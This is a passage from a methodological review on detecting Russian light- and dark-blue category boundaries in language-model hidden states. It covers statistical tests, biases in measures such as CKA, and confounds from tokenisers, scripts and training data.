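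### Which layers to examine

The researcher can calculate a boundary effect at every layer, but studies differ on where to expect the largest one. In Loyola and colleagues' data, hidden states matched human colour distances best in the first few layers. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) compared models trained only on English with models trained on English and one other language. The positions of English concepts differed slightly between the two kinds of model, and this difference was small at the input, largest in the middle layers and smaller again at the end.

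The researcher should therefore report results for every layer, because the three answers set out earlier differ in where the effect appears. If the main test needs a single layer, the researcher can choose the one where the boundary between blue and green, which English and Russian share, is clearest in both languages. The researcher should look at *goluboy* and *siniy* only after making this choice. Choosing the layer with the largest Russian effect would bias the test towards finding an effect.

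### Checking a boundary effect

If the lexical boundary causes the effect, the effect should be largest when the researcher puts the boundary where the model switches from one word to the other. In the invented table, moving the boundary to the third blue makes the second and fourth blues the opposite-side pair. The same-side pairs are then the fourth and sixth and the fifth and seventh, which average 0.225 in Russian and 0.205 in English. The boundary effect falls to 0.025 in Russian and 0.005 in English, and the difference between the languages falls from 0.08 to 0.02. Moving the boundary to the fifth blue gives the same figures. If the difference were just as large with the boundary at the second or sixth blue, the words would be an unlikely cause.

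The control range of greens goes through the same steps, with an imaginary boundary in its middle, and should show almost no difference between the languages. The effect should appear in both languages at the boundary between blue and green, so the difference there should also be small.

The researcher should also calculate the difference separately for each carrier sentence. An average of 0.08 over eight sentences could come from a difference of about 0.08 in every sentence, or from 0.64 in one and zero in the other seven. In the second case, the difference would be an effect of that one sentence rather than of Russian.

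A permutation test gives the probability of an average difference at least this large if the language had no effect. In that case, swapping the Russian and English labels within any pair of translated sentences would not matter. With eight pairs, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways of swapping or not swapping. The researcher calculates the average difference for each and counts how many are at least as large as the real one. If only the real labelling gives a difference that large, the probability is 1/256, or 0.4%. To cover all 17 sets of hidden states at once, the researcher records the largest difference at any layer for each of the 256 labellings and compares the largest real difference with those.

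Shuffling the 21 distances themselves would be a mistake because they are not independent. Each blue takes part in six pairs, so one oddly placed colour changes six distances together. Schütt and colleagues make this point about brain data and resample whole stimuli instead of pairs. For the conclusion to hold for new sentences and new colours, both need resampling. Schütt and colleagues found that the simplest way of resampling both at once counts random variation three times, which makes real effects harder to detect. They instead estimate the true variance as 2(Vs + Vc) − Vb, where Vs, Vc and Vb are the variances from resampling sentences alone, colours alone and both together. They developed this correction for experiments with human subjects and stimuli, and here the sentences take the place of the subjects. Leaving colours out of a single series of seven evenly spaced blues would ruin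 the spacing, so it makes more sense to resample several parallel series.

A permutation test can show that an effect is larger than chance even when the effect is small. In the comparison of 81 languages, Wang and colleagues shuffled the concept labels 2,000 times. Agreement between languages was always higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, but it was still weak.

All these checks use one trained model, and a second model trained in the same way could give a different result by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues measured this variation by training several English-only models from different random starting points, and counted a language effect only if it exceeded the average difference between those models. Most researchers can't retrain a large model several times, so they should instead run the test on several existing multilingual models and report the result for each.

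### Apparent categories in random data

A hidden state has thousands of numbers, but a colour experiment may have only seven colours. With so few points in so many dimensions, even random points can seem to form categories.

If each blue had a random hidden state of 2,048 numbers, the cosine between any two would average 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√2048, or about 0.022. Nearly all the cosine distances would lie between 0.96 and 1.04, so the colours would all be about equally far apart. A flat surface could then separate any group of them from the rest, and a simple classifier could perfectly learn all 63 ways of splitting seven colours into two groups. A classifier's 100% accuracy on its training colours is therefore not evidence that the model separates *goluboy* from *siniy* as categories, since the classifier would do as well at separating blues 1, 4 and 6 from the others.

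Researchers had reported that in the language model Gemma-2B, categories such as kinds of animal form neat shapes with one category at each corner, and that the directions for a category and its subcategories lie at right angles. The LessWrong post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* describes the same analysis on five nonsense categories, each made of roughly a hundred unrelated words. These also formed neat shapes, as did animal categories when random numbers replaced the model's trained ones. One of the original researchers responded with a stricter test that split the words before estimating each category. Shuffled words then lost their right angles, while the real categories kept them. A colour study would also benefit from splitting its data before estimating anything.

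A measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA), which many studies of hidden states use, has a similar problem. For each of two representations, the researcher makes a table of how similar every stimulus is to every other, and subtracts the averages so that each row and column sums to zero. If the resulting tables are K and L, then

CKA = Σ KL / √(Σ K² × Σ L²)

The sums run over all the cells. A score of 1 means that the two representations have the same pattern of similarities. But the score also approaches 1 for unrelated random data when there are many more numbers per stimulus than stimuli, as Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe show in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024). When both representations have P numbers for each of N stimuli, the expected score for random data is roughly P/(P + N + 1). With 2,048 numbers per colour,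 this is 0.94 for 122 colours and above 0.99 for seven.

Murphy and colleagues then compared image-recognition networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. When they shuffled which recording belonged to which picture, the standard score barely changed. A corrected score, which leaves out each stimulus's similarity to itself, fell to zero as it should. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* reports that averaging can also raise alignment between unrelated sets of representations, so a researcher who averages hidden states also needs the shuffled comparison.

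The boundary effect is less vulnerable than these measures because c averages zero in random data, where opposite-side and same-side pairs are equally far apart on average. But searching for the effect can produce false positives: with 17 sets of hidden states and five possible boundaries, about four of the 85 effects would pass a 5% test by chance. The researcher therefore fixes the boundary from the naming data and corrects for the number of layers.

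Two more baselines are worth running. The first is an untrained copy of the model, with the same design and tokeniser but random parameters. An effect that appears in this copy cannot come from learning Russian. The second, for studies that use colour words, is a simpler method such as GloVe, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it occurs with. This baseline shows how much of the result needs a language model. In *The Shades of Meaning*, Xu and Chung predicted RGB values from representations of English and Chinese colour names. They scored predictions for names left out of the training on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average colour. For English names, Mistral 7B's representations scored 0.597 and GloVe's scored 0.595. Shuffling the colours lowered these scores to −0.37 and −0.45, which ruled out chance, but the comparison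 with GloVe showed that Mistral 7B had added almost nothing.

The same project had too many dimensions for one of its measures, which finds combinations of hidden-state numbers that correlate with colour values. With more than 4,000 numbers per name and about 2,000 names, some of the correlations were always exactly 1. Xu and Chung had to compress the hidden states to get meaningful results.

### The nearest existing study

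Nobody appears to have run this procedure on an unnamed colour in two languages. Loyola and colleagues came closest in October 2026. They tested whether colour distances in six models (Gemma-2 in two sizes, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and PaliGemma2) match human ones and whether they match across languages.

Their main dataset has 8,521 plain descriptions, such as "dark green", in ten languages from a colour-naming study. Of these, 4,677 are in English and 200 are in Russian. A second dataset has 21,364 names in six languages from a website where anyone can name a colour. Many of these names are figurative, such as "garden's darkest night". The site does not record the language of each name, so the researchers used a language-identification program and then GPT-4o to sort the names by language. They also used 122 Munsell samples with known CIELAB values as a perceptual reference.

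The researchers averaged the hidden states over each description's tokens, calculated the similarities between descriptions, and used CKA to compare them with the similarities in CIELAB. For the two sets of descriptions, the match peaked between the input and layer 6 and had fallen by about 80% at the last layer. The match for the Munsell samples was better and fell less. Part of this difference came from the small number of samples, since it narrowed when the researchers also cut the English descriptions to 122. The reduced English descriptions had best scores between 0.20 and 0.26 and last-layer scores between 0.08 and 0.17.

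In three of the five models in that check, the best match was at the input layer, before the model had done any processing. There, the hidden states of "dark green" and "light green" are close because both contain "green". The colours are also fairly close in CIELAB, so a good match may reflect shared words more than any representation of colour.

Shared words would also explain why English descriptions with a basic colour word matched CIELAB so much better than descriptions without one. Sample size can't explain that gap in the four larger models. Smaller samples tend to raise CKA, and there were fewer descriptions without a basic colour word (1,761) than with one (2,916), so sample size would tend to favour the descriptions without one.

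To compare languages, the researchers matched colours described in two languages and calculated how similar the two patterns of distances were. The table gives the average similarity over language pairs.

| Model | Input layer | Halfway | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
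| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

Agreement was highest at the input in every model. Most of the decline in Llama and Mistral came before the halfway point, while almost all of the decline in PaliGemma2 came after it. Loyola and colleagues interpret the decline as a change from word patterns that languages share to processing specific to each language.

They also found that agreement tended to be higher at layers where the hidden states spread over more dimensions, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.99. They suggest that layers with fewer active dimensions cannot preserve fine distinctions. However, they give the uncorrected formula for CKA, whose score rises with the number of dimensions even for unrelated data, so some of the correlation may come from the measure. Their shuffled and random baselines scored close to zero against CIELAB, which has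 only three dimensions. A comparison between two languages needs its own baselines because both sides have thousands of dimensions.

To test whether these patterns matter for tasks, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from hidden states. Probes that classified colours as warm or cool reached 96.7% accuracy at layer 6 of Mistral, 95.0% at layer 4 of Llama and 90.8% at layer 2 of Qwen. In Llama, the layers that best matched CIELAB also tended to be the best for this task, with a correlation of 0.70 on the website's colour names. This link was much weaker overall. Of 120 such correlations across measures, tasks, models and datasets, 15 were statistically significant, and about six would be expected by chance. A probe could also score well by detecting the word "red" in a description.

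Loyola and colleagues recognise several weaknesses in their similarity measure, CKA. It can give different results from other measures, and it can change when a network's behaviour doesn't. It also depends on a setting for how quickly similarity falls with distance, and they tried only one value. They therefore use the scores to compare layers, not to measure absolute agreement, and also report rank correlations.

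Even with a better measure, this would not be a test of lexical boundaries, because the stimuli were colour descriptions, whose wording changed with the language. The score also covers the whole colour space at once, which can easily hide a boundary, as the invented example with a correlation of 0.997 shows. The study deals with the two Russian blues only in an appendix, which lists twelve basic Russian colour words. The list includes both *siniy* and *goluboy*, and the appendix cites the 2007 experiment on Russian speakers as the reason. The researchers used such lists to mark which descriptions contain a basic colour word, but they did not compare pairs of blues on either side of the boundary.

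A researcher could run the missing test on the six models, which are available to download. They would give the models colour codes in Russian and English sentences instead of descriptions, still measure distances layer by layer, and calculate the boundary effect in each language rather than a single agreement score.

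## How shared tokens and scripts can imitate a category

Most studies of categories in language models compare words rather than colour codes, and the way a tokeniser splits words can make them seem to form a category. Words that share a token may have similar representations despite different meanings, while splitting words differently may give them dissimilar representations even when they mean the same thing. Colour codes have a milder version of this problem, because their digits change along with the colour.

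### Closer together or further apart

Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, trained 24 small models, each on English and one of six other languages, and controlled which tokens the two languages shared. A shared token may mean the same in both languages, like "actor" in English and Spanish, or something unrelated, like "pie", which is Spanish for "foot". In one version, the languages shared only the tokens whose meanings matched least. In the models that paired English with Turkish, Chinese, Arabic or Swahili, these mismatched tokens had more similar hidden states across the two languages than tokens with matching meanings, which the languages did not share. In these models, sharing a token was enough to make hidden states similar even when the meanings were unrelated. In the Spanish and German models, both groups of tokens were about equally similar. Shared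 tokens may also partly explain why the colour descriptions that Loyola and colleagues studied agreed best across languages at the input layer.

Separate tokens have the opposite effect. Kallini and colleagues further trained their models on English questions about whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on the same kind of question in the other language. The English–Spanish model with ordinary shared tokens answered 75% of the Spanish questions correctly. The version with no shared tokens answered 43% correctly, not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

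Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained models on two copies of English that were identical except that each piece of text had a different token in each copy. They added invented facts to the training text, for example about a company that sells silver-plated bicycles. They then measured how much reading a fact in one copy helped the model answer questions in the other, as a percentage of the help it got from reading the fact in the same copy. The score was −2.6%, which amounts to no help. A much larger model, with 7 billion parameters, scored −1.5%.

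The models had nevertheless learned similar arrangements of tokens for both copies, and a simple transformation could largely line them up. Directly comparing the numbers for "blue" in the two copies would therefore make the representations look unrelated, even though the distances within each copy follow much the same pattern. The boundary effect uses distances within one language, so it avoids part of this problem. Gaber and colleagues tested knowledge of facts, not categories, so their result can't show how a model would divide a range of blues.

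The number of tokens per word matters too. Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024), in *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, found that older English models generally rate two words as more similar when the tokeniser splits both than when it leaves both whole. If a tokeniser split all the *goluboy* words and left all the *siniy* words whole, the *goluboy* words could look like a category for that reason alone.

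### Numbers either side of 10

Numbers show how large such an effect can be. Cacioli looked for categories in the hidden states of six models as they processed numbers from 4 to 20, and again from 70 to 130. The numbers appeared in sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed". If the models had no categories, the distance between two numbers should depend on their ratio, so the prediction for numbers x and y is

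distance = |log x − log y|

This gives a distance of 0.118 between 8 and 9, 0.105 between 9 and 10, and 0.095 between 10 and 11. The other prediction adds 1 whenever one number has more digits than the other, so the distance between 9 and 10 becomes 1.105 and the other two stay the same. Cacioli measured how well each prediction matched the ranking of the actual distances, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

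The prediction with the added term matched better in every layer of the main analysis, in all six models. The table gives the average gain at each boundary. Its last column shows how much variation in distances near 10 the boundary explained beyond what the ratio of the numbers explained.

| Model | Tokens for 9 and for 10 | Gain at 10 | Gain at 100 | Extra variance at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1 and 1 | 0.023 | 0.319 | 5.0% |
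| Llama 3 8B (base) | 1 and 1 | 0.032 | 0.305 | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 and 2 | 0.035 | 0.162 | 7.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 2 and 3 | 0.060 | 0.268 | 14.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1 and 2 | 0.063 | 0.279 | 17.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 2 and 3 | 0.087 | 0.476 | 26.7% |

The effect was specific to these boundaries. When Cacioli placed an imaginary boundary at 15, the added term made the prediction worse in every model. At 150, it improved the prediction by 0.012 to 0.042, far less than at 100.

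Most of the models could not name the category that their hidden states seemed to contain. When asked whether a number had one digit or two, Gemma switched its answer at exactly 10 and Qwen at 11 or 12, but Llama, Mistral and Phi had no switching point near the boundary. Similarly, in a colour experiment, if the hidden states have a gap between two blues but the model doesn't change words there, the form of the stimulus may have produced the gap.

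Token counts alone do not explain the gap, because both Llama models show it and their tokeniser has a single token for each of 9, 10, 99 and 100. The other four models use one more token for 10 than for 9. The Llama models' gains at 10 are the smallest in the table, as they would be if an extra token enlarged the gap. At 100, however, the Llama models' gains are larger than those of Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, whose tokenisers add a token there.

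Cacioli concludes that the change in the number of characters is enough to produce the gap. This is hard to reconcile with Llama's input, because Llama receives 10 as one token, not as separate characters. It can only have learned from its training text that 10 resembles other two-digit numbers, for instance because people use them in similar contexts. The gap in Llama may therefore reflect how people use numbers in writing. For colour research, this means that matching token counts does not remove every effect of format, and that a gap that remains after matching need not come from colour words.

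A colour series can contain the same kind of boundary by accident. In the series of seven blues described earlier, the red value is 114 in the third blue and 92 in the fourth. If a researcher writes the codes in decimal, the red value drops from three digits to two almost exactly where the invented Russian boundary lies. Hex codes avoid this because they always use two characters for each value.

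### Hot and cold

Cacioli also tested a category that exists in words but not in the format of the numbers. The models processed 18 temperatures between −20 and 100°C, with the boundary between "cold" and "hot" at about 22°C. Adding a term for this boundary worsened the prediction in all six models, by 0.009 to 0.069. Cacioli takes this as strong evidence that knowing a pair of words is not enough to create a gap in this setting.

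If that held for words in general, the Russian blues would be unlikely to show a boundary effect, but hot and cold are a weak test because the words have no fixed boundary. A temperature of 25°C is hot for an office and cold for a cup of tea. English speakers can also say "warm", "cool" or "mild", whereas everyday Russian has only *goluboy* and *siniy* for blue.

The temperatures also differ in format. Those below zero have a minus sign, 10 has one more digit than 9, and 100 has one more than 99. Cacioli's results suggest that such changes push numbers apart. Here they would separate temperatures on the same side of the hot/cold boundary, such as 9 and 10, which would help hide any gap at 22. The added term also had a fixed size, so the prediction could fit worse even if the models had a small hot/cold effect. A regression that estimates the size from the data would be a fairer test.

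Cacioli acknowledges that hot and cold are fuzzy categories and suggests testing sharper ones, such as singular and plural. Comparing languages would be even better, because researchers could use the same temperatures as a baseline in a language that puts the boundary between hot and cold elsewhere.

### Invented words and an intervention

Cacioli tested whether an ordered series could produce a gap without digits by replacing the numbers 4 to 20 with 17 invented words, such as "glorp" and "blicket". When the prompt did not give the words an order, the added term had no consistent effect, changing the match by between −0.023 and +0.004. When the prompt listed the words in order, the added term improved the match by 0.004 to 0.017. The gain with real numbers was about 2 to 16 times as large, depending on the model.

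Cacioli suggests that the models learned a weak category from the order alone. But nothing in the list marked a boundary, so the small gain may be what the method produces for any ordered series. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the invented words gave 0.012 and the real numbers 0.023, so the method could account for about half of that model's effect at 10. Its effect at 100 is far too large to explain this way.

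Cacioli then tested whether Llama 3 8B Instruct uses the gap when it compares numbers. The model almost always gave the right answer when asked which of two numbers was larger, so Cacioli measured its confidence, the difference between its scores for the two answers. Cacioli found the direction in the hidden states that best separated numbers below 10 from the rest, added it at one layer at a time and measured the change in confidence. At layer 5 the change was 0.621, compared with 0.009 for random directions of the same size. At layer 16 it was only 0.018, compared with 0.002 for random directions. The gap was clearest in the middle and later layers, where adding the direction barely changed the model's confidence. Cacioli tried this on only one model, but the result is a reason not to assume that the layer with the largest boundary effect is the one that matters for behaviour.

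### Language or script

Comparing Russian with English also means comparing Cyrillic with Latin letters. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tested whether the difference in language or the difference in script matters more to a model's language-specific parts. In four models from the Llama and Gemma families, they looked for units that were active mainly for one language or a few. Each unit was either a single neuron or a feature that a separate program had extracted from many neurons.

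They repeated the search after converting the text of several languages, including Russian, Bulgarian and Hindi, into Latin letters. If the units marked the language itself, the researchers should have found mostly the same ones. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of units found in both searches by the number found in either, so 1 means identical sets and 0 means no units in common. The overlap was typically below 0.3. Shuffling the word order had much less effect, and for languages with distinctive scripts the overlap often stayed above 0.7. The units found with the converted text also had close to zero overlap with the English units.

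Verma and colleagues considered whether the tokeniser could fully explain the difference, since new letters mean new tokens. In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap for single neurons rose only slightly in the middle layers, to about 0.3, so the difference lasted well beyond the input. Larger models could also translate much of the converted text, so it is unlikely that they simply failed to understand it.

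This method may miss colour concepts because it selects the units that best distinguish languages, and a model could recognise a language by its script while keeping its meanings in other units. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) found evidence that meanings are shared across scripts. Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and any sentence converts exactly from one to the other. Karne gave Gemma models 30 sentences in both scripts and compared all the features active at the end of each sentence. The overlap was 0.58 for the same sentence in two scripts and 0.28 for unrelated sentences. Rewording a sentence within one script gave 0.54, so changing the script altered the features slightly less than changing the wording. The overlap between scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest.

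Both studies can be right if models share most features of meaning across scripts but keep separate features for recognising or producing each script. Serbian also appears in both scripts in everyday writing, whereas Russian in Latin letters is less common. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, found that the two scripts of Hindi and of Arabic become easier to tell apart in the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a single direction to the hidden states in those layers switched the output's script while largely preserving its meaning.

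Script alone is unlikely to create a boundary among colour codes, because the Cyrillic letters around a code are the same for every blue. The risk is greater in a study that compares colour words, because the spelling differs from one blue to the next.

### A report of two Russian blues in Llama 3.1

*The Shape of Blue*, a post by an independent researcher, tests the Russian boundary in Llama 3.1. The researcher gave the model Russian and English colour terms and examined their hidden states in each of its 32 layers. A clean boundary separated the Russian terms for light blue from those for dark blue in 26 layers. The English terms separated cleanly in about 40% of the layers. The post concludes that language creates the categories.

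Shared word parts alone could produce the pattern the post reports. The Russian term *svetlo-siniy*, literally "light *siniy*", grouped with the *siniy* words and not with *goluboy*, which the post treats as a sign that the categories follow the internal logic of Russian. But *svetlo-siniy* contains the word *siniy*, so the two would probably have similar hidden states even if the model knew nothing about colour. In English, the shared word "blue" would likewise make the hidden states of the light and dark terms more similar.

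A Russian speaker would also call *svetlo-siniy* a kind of *siniy*, so the grouping is correct, but spelling and meaning both predict it. Testing terms that belong to a group but don't contain its basic word would separate the two explanations. For example, *lazurnyy* (azure) should group with *goluboy*, and *ultramarinovyy* (ultramarine) with *siniy*.

The post also doesn't list the terms, say how the tokeniser cut them or compare them with random words. That comparison is essential, because even random points separate cleanly when there are so few of them. The post doesn't explain the measure either, so it is unclear why the English terms did not separate in every layer. The researcher may have reduced the number of dimensions first.

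*Russian Blues*, an earlier post by the same researcher, found two clusters of Russian blues in fastText, a method similar to GloVe. This isn't independent support, because fastText builds each word's vector partly from the letter sequences in it, so words that share a root start out close together.

### Controls and what each one rules out

The most useful control is to give each colour as a code, because the code is the same string in the Russian and English stimuli, which rules out differences in spelling. But the characters in the code could still produce a gap that Russian text happens to enlarge. A researcher can check for this by putting the same characters in a sentence that isn't about colour, such as "The part with serial number 5C84B4 weighs two kilograms". If the Russian gap is just as large there, the characters are a likelier cause than the colours.

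Transliteration tests the effect of the surrounding script. The Russian sentence about the box becomes "Korobka tsveta #5C84B4 vesit dva kilogramma", with the same words and grammar in Latin letters. A boundary effect that survives this change doesn't depend on Cyrillic. An effect that disappears is harder to interpret, because the model may not treat the transliterated sentence as normal Russian. The researcher should therefore repeat the naming test in transliterated Russian and check that the model still uses *goluboy* and *siniy*.

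Writing Russian in Latin letters is not enough to make a model process it as English. Gaber and colleagues trained a model on English and Arabic and found that reading a fact in one language helped the model only 0.9% as much as reading it in the other. When they wrote the Arabic in Latin letters, this figure was −0.3%. Replacing each Arabic word with an English word of the same meaning, in the original Arabic order, raised it to 12.6%. When they shuffled the dictionary so that the words no longer matched in meaning, the figure fell to 3.0%.

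Changing the script also changes the length of the text in tokens. *One Form to Transfer Them All* (2026) compares models trained on eight languages in different written forms. Each form has its own tokeniser, all with the same vocabulary size, and the study measures how many tokens the languages share and how long the texts become. A colour study should report the same two figures for its Russian, transliterated and English sentences.

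Comparing pairs of languages can separate the effect of script from that of word boundaries without any artificial text. Some pairs share a script but divide colours differently, and others divide colours alike but use different scripts. Serbian is written in both Cyrillic and Latin, so it adds a pair in which only the script changes. Its ordinary word for blue is *plavi*, though the naming test would have to confirm that the model uses it for both light and dark blues.

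| Comparison | Script | Colour words | If categories follow words | If the effect follows script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Vietnamese | Same | Only English separates blue from green | Gap in English only | No difference |
| Russian and Serbian in Cyrillic | Same | Only Russian separates light from dark blue | Gap in Russian only | No difference |
| Russian and Greek | Different | Both separate light from dark blue | Gap in both | Difference |
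| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | Different | Same | No difference | Difference |

No single row is conclusive, because any two languages also differ in how much training text the model has seen. A result that matches the prediction for words in all four rows would be hard to attribute to script. The Greek and Russian boundaries may fall at different lightness levels, so the researcher should locate each separately.

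Invented words are most useful for studies that compare colour terms. A researcher could add the Russian for "light" and "dark" to two invented roots to make *svetlo-blicket*, *tyomno-blicket*, *svetlo-glorp* and *tyomno-glorp*, written in Cyrillic. If these separate into a "blicket" group and a "glorp" group as cleanly as the real terms separate into *siniy* and *goluboy*, shared word parts are enough to produce the result in *The Shape of Blue*. The serial-number sentence is a similar test for colour codes.

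Matching token counts rules out gaps caused by stimuli having different numbers of tokens. Before choosing the final colours, the researcher runs every candidate code through the model's tokeniser and keeps only those it splits the same way. If one code in the series comes out as four tokens and the others as three, a small change to the shade will often produce a code that matches. The surrounding sentences need the same check, although an exact match between Russian and English is rarely possible. Llama's results with numbers show that equal counts are a minimum requirement and don't prove that the format has no effect. Cacioli suggests a stronger check, which is to split the same stimuli with different tokenisers.

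Character- and byte-level models have no tokeniser that could join or split words unevenly. They read individual letters, or the bytes that computers use to store them. If a boundary effect appears in both these models and ordinary ones, the way a tokeniser cuts the text can't be the cause. Spelling still matters, since 10 has one more character than 9 and *svetlo-siniy* contains *siniy*. Scripts also still differ, because in the usual encoding a Cyrillic letter takes two bytes and a basic Latin letter takes one. Gaber and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether knowledge passes more easily between scripts in these models, so a researcher can't assume that a byte-level model will share its colour categories across Russian and English.

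## How training data can produce or hide the effect

Matching the tokens and scripts of the prompts doesn't control for the text the model learned from, which a researcher usually can't change and often can't see. That text can make the colour categories of two languages look more alike than their words are, or create a difference unrelated to their words.

### Translations

Multilingual training text contains many translations. Some documents include the same passage in two languages, such as a thesis with abstracts in French and English, and developers often add pairs of translated sentences. A model trained on many texts that pair "blue" with *goluboy* or *siniy* may learn to treat the Russian words as variants of "blue", which would shrink the boundary effect in Russian text.

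Researchers disagree about how strongly translations lead a model to represent different languages similarly. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, trained four models on 200 billion tokens of English and Finnish, with paired sentences making up 0, 1, 2 or 5% of the text. In the middle layers of all four models, the hidden states for the English and Finnish versions of a sentence were closely related, with a correlation of about 0.7. The model without pairs had somewhat more neurons that responded mainly to one language. All four models, including the one without pairs, took 5% of their text from the same translation collections, so the study tests the effect of pairing sentences, which is narrower than the effect of translation.

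Representations of two languages can also become similar without translated training text, so similarity is not a sign that a model was trained on translations. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares models that each learned a single language from unrelated text. One rotation was enough to map an English model's hidden states onto those of a German model. When the researchers put rotated English states into the German model during a factual question, it usually switched to the English model's answer.

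Single words seem to depend on translations more than sentences do. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models on English and either French, German or Spanish. About 2% of the text consisted of documents in two languages. Removing these documents cut the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8, and restoring only those that contained translations raised it to 20.2. They also measured how often the hidden state of a word or sentence was closest to that of its translation.

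| Layer (of 24) | Words, all documents | Words, bilingual documents removed | Sentences, all documents | Sentences, bilingual documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.7% | 19.7% | 60.6% | 55.9% |
| 12 | 68.7% | 55.1% | 93.7% | 92.5% |

A colour boundary is a fact about single words, so the columns for words matter more here. Neither study tested colours.

Documents that mix languages without translating had a weaker influence on translation in one study and a strong influence on sentence similarity in another. Shao and colleagues got a translation score of only 12.4 when they put those documents back into the training data. *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni* (2026) reports that training on coherent mixed-language text made translated sentences more alike in the model, whereas swapping in foreign words at random did not.

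If the training text is public, a researcher can search it for bilingual documents. Shao and colleagues identified the language of every sentence, calculated how evenly each document was split between two languages, and flagged any document with more than a trace of the second one. This left 5% of the text, and a large language model checked it and confirmed about 2%. The search misses a Russian page that somebody translated from English and published alone. A more direct check is to train one English–Russian model with the bilingual documents and another without them, and see whether the boundary effect is larger in the second.

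### Unequal amounts of text

Most multilingual models are trained on far more English than Russian. A model with weak Russian may use *goluboy* and *siniy* inconsistently, which would blur the boundary between them. It may also apply English colour categories to Russian. Either would make the effect look smaller than it would in a model with strong Russian.

*The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) tested the second possibility with two copies of English that differed only in their tokens. When each copy made up half the text, tokens with the same meaning had unrelated representations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.02. When the split was 90 to 10, the similarity rose to 0.28. The model also performed as well on the rarer copy as a separate model would have after training on twice as much of it. The dominant copy therefore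 drew the rarer copy's representations towards its own. With real English and French, the rarer language still benefited from the common one, but the researchers could not establish that the imbalance was the cause.

Unequal training data also seems to affect colour names. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* reports that the models it tested had 13 colour terms in common in Spanish but only six or seven in French, Italian and Portuguese. Closely related languages are unlikely to differ that much in their colour words, so the researchers attribute the difference to the training data.

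Russian and English share the boundary between blue and green. If the model separates those colours as clearly in Russian text as in English text, weak Russian is a poor explanation for a missing gap between light and dark blue. If the dominant language sets the categories, a model trained mostly on Russian should also separate light from dark blue in English text.

### Subject matter and culture

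A text-only model has to learn colour words from the contexts they appear in. Russian speakers, for example, call light-blue eyes *goluboy* and blue whales *siniy*, so the two words appear in different contexts. Learning from these differences is not a flaw in itself, but the subjects people write about can also differ between languages for reasons unrelated to the words. If Russian training text happened to contain much more about ships and uniforms than English text does, the model might treat dark blue as distinct in Russian even if the language had only one word for blue.

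The language of a prompt can affect a model's output through a culture's habits as well as its vocabulary. Hu and colleagues asked American and Chinese models to produce landscape pictures. The pictures contained an average of 10.71 objects when the prompt was in Chinese and 8.91 when it was in English, which matches a known difference between East Asian and North American people. Chinese word boundaries would not explain the extra objects.

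A researcher can detect this problem by varying the subject and keeping the language fixed. The Russian gap should appear at the same shade in sentences about boxes, paint, eyes and whales. If it appears only in sentences about eyes, it reflects what the model learned about eyes rather than a general Russian colour boundary. When training a new model, the researcher can also use Russian text from two sources, such as news and children's books, and check whether the gap falls in the same place for both.

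### Published accounts of the experiment

Russian's two words for blue are one of the best-known examples in the psychology of language, and a model's training data probably describes them many times. *Language and Color Perception*, an article about Mongolian and Chinese speakers, summarises the 2007 study's main results in a few sentences. A model trained on such summaries can predict how a Russian speaker will behave without having two categories of blue itself.

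This contamination would produce a false effect in any test whose prompt resembles the original experiment. In a test of hidden states, it could instead hide a real effect. English articles that explain *goluboy* and *siniy* teach the model the distinction in English, so the gap might appear for English text too, which would shrink the difference between the languages.

Researchers can ask the model what the experiment with Russian speakers found. If it answers correctly, they should assume the experiment was in its training data and avoid prompts that mention Russian speakers, squares or reaction times. They can also describe a made-up language with two words for green and ask how quickly its speakers tell greens apart. If the model predicts that speakers will be faster when the two greens have different names, it is applying the general finding of the literature, and it may be doing the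 same when it answers about Russian.

Where the training text is public, the summaries are easy to find by searching for the two Russian words in Latin letters, because the words rarely appear together in that form outside writing about language. The search has to cover variant spellings such as *goluboj* and *sinij*. Removing those documents and retraining would show how much they matter, though nobody can do this for a large commercial model. Testing a boundary that no literature describes would avoid the problem.

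### Forty matched models

The four problems are hard to separate in existing models. The six models that Loyola and colleagues examined differ in training text, size, architecture and tokeniser, so we can't tell from their study why colour patterns in the last layer matched more closely across languages in Llama than in the smaller Gemma.

Mukherjee and colleagues removed most of these differences in *Double Trouble*, published in August 2026. They trained 40 models, each with 310 million parameters and the same architecture, tokeniser and training procedure. Some learned only English. The others learned English and one of eight other languages: Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German. They tested whether the second language changed how a model represents English concepts.

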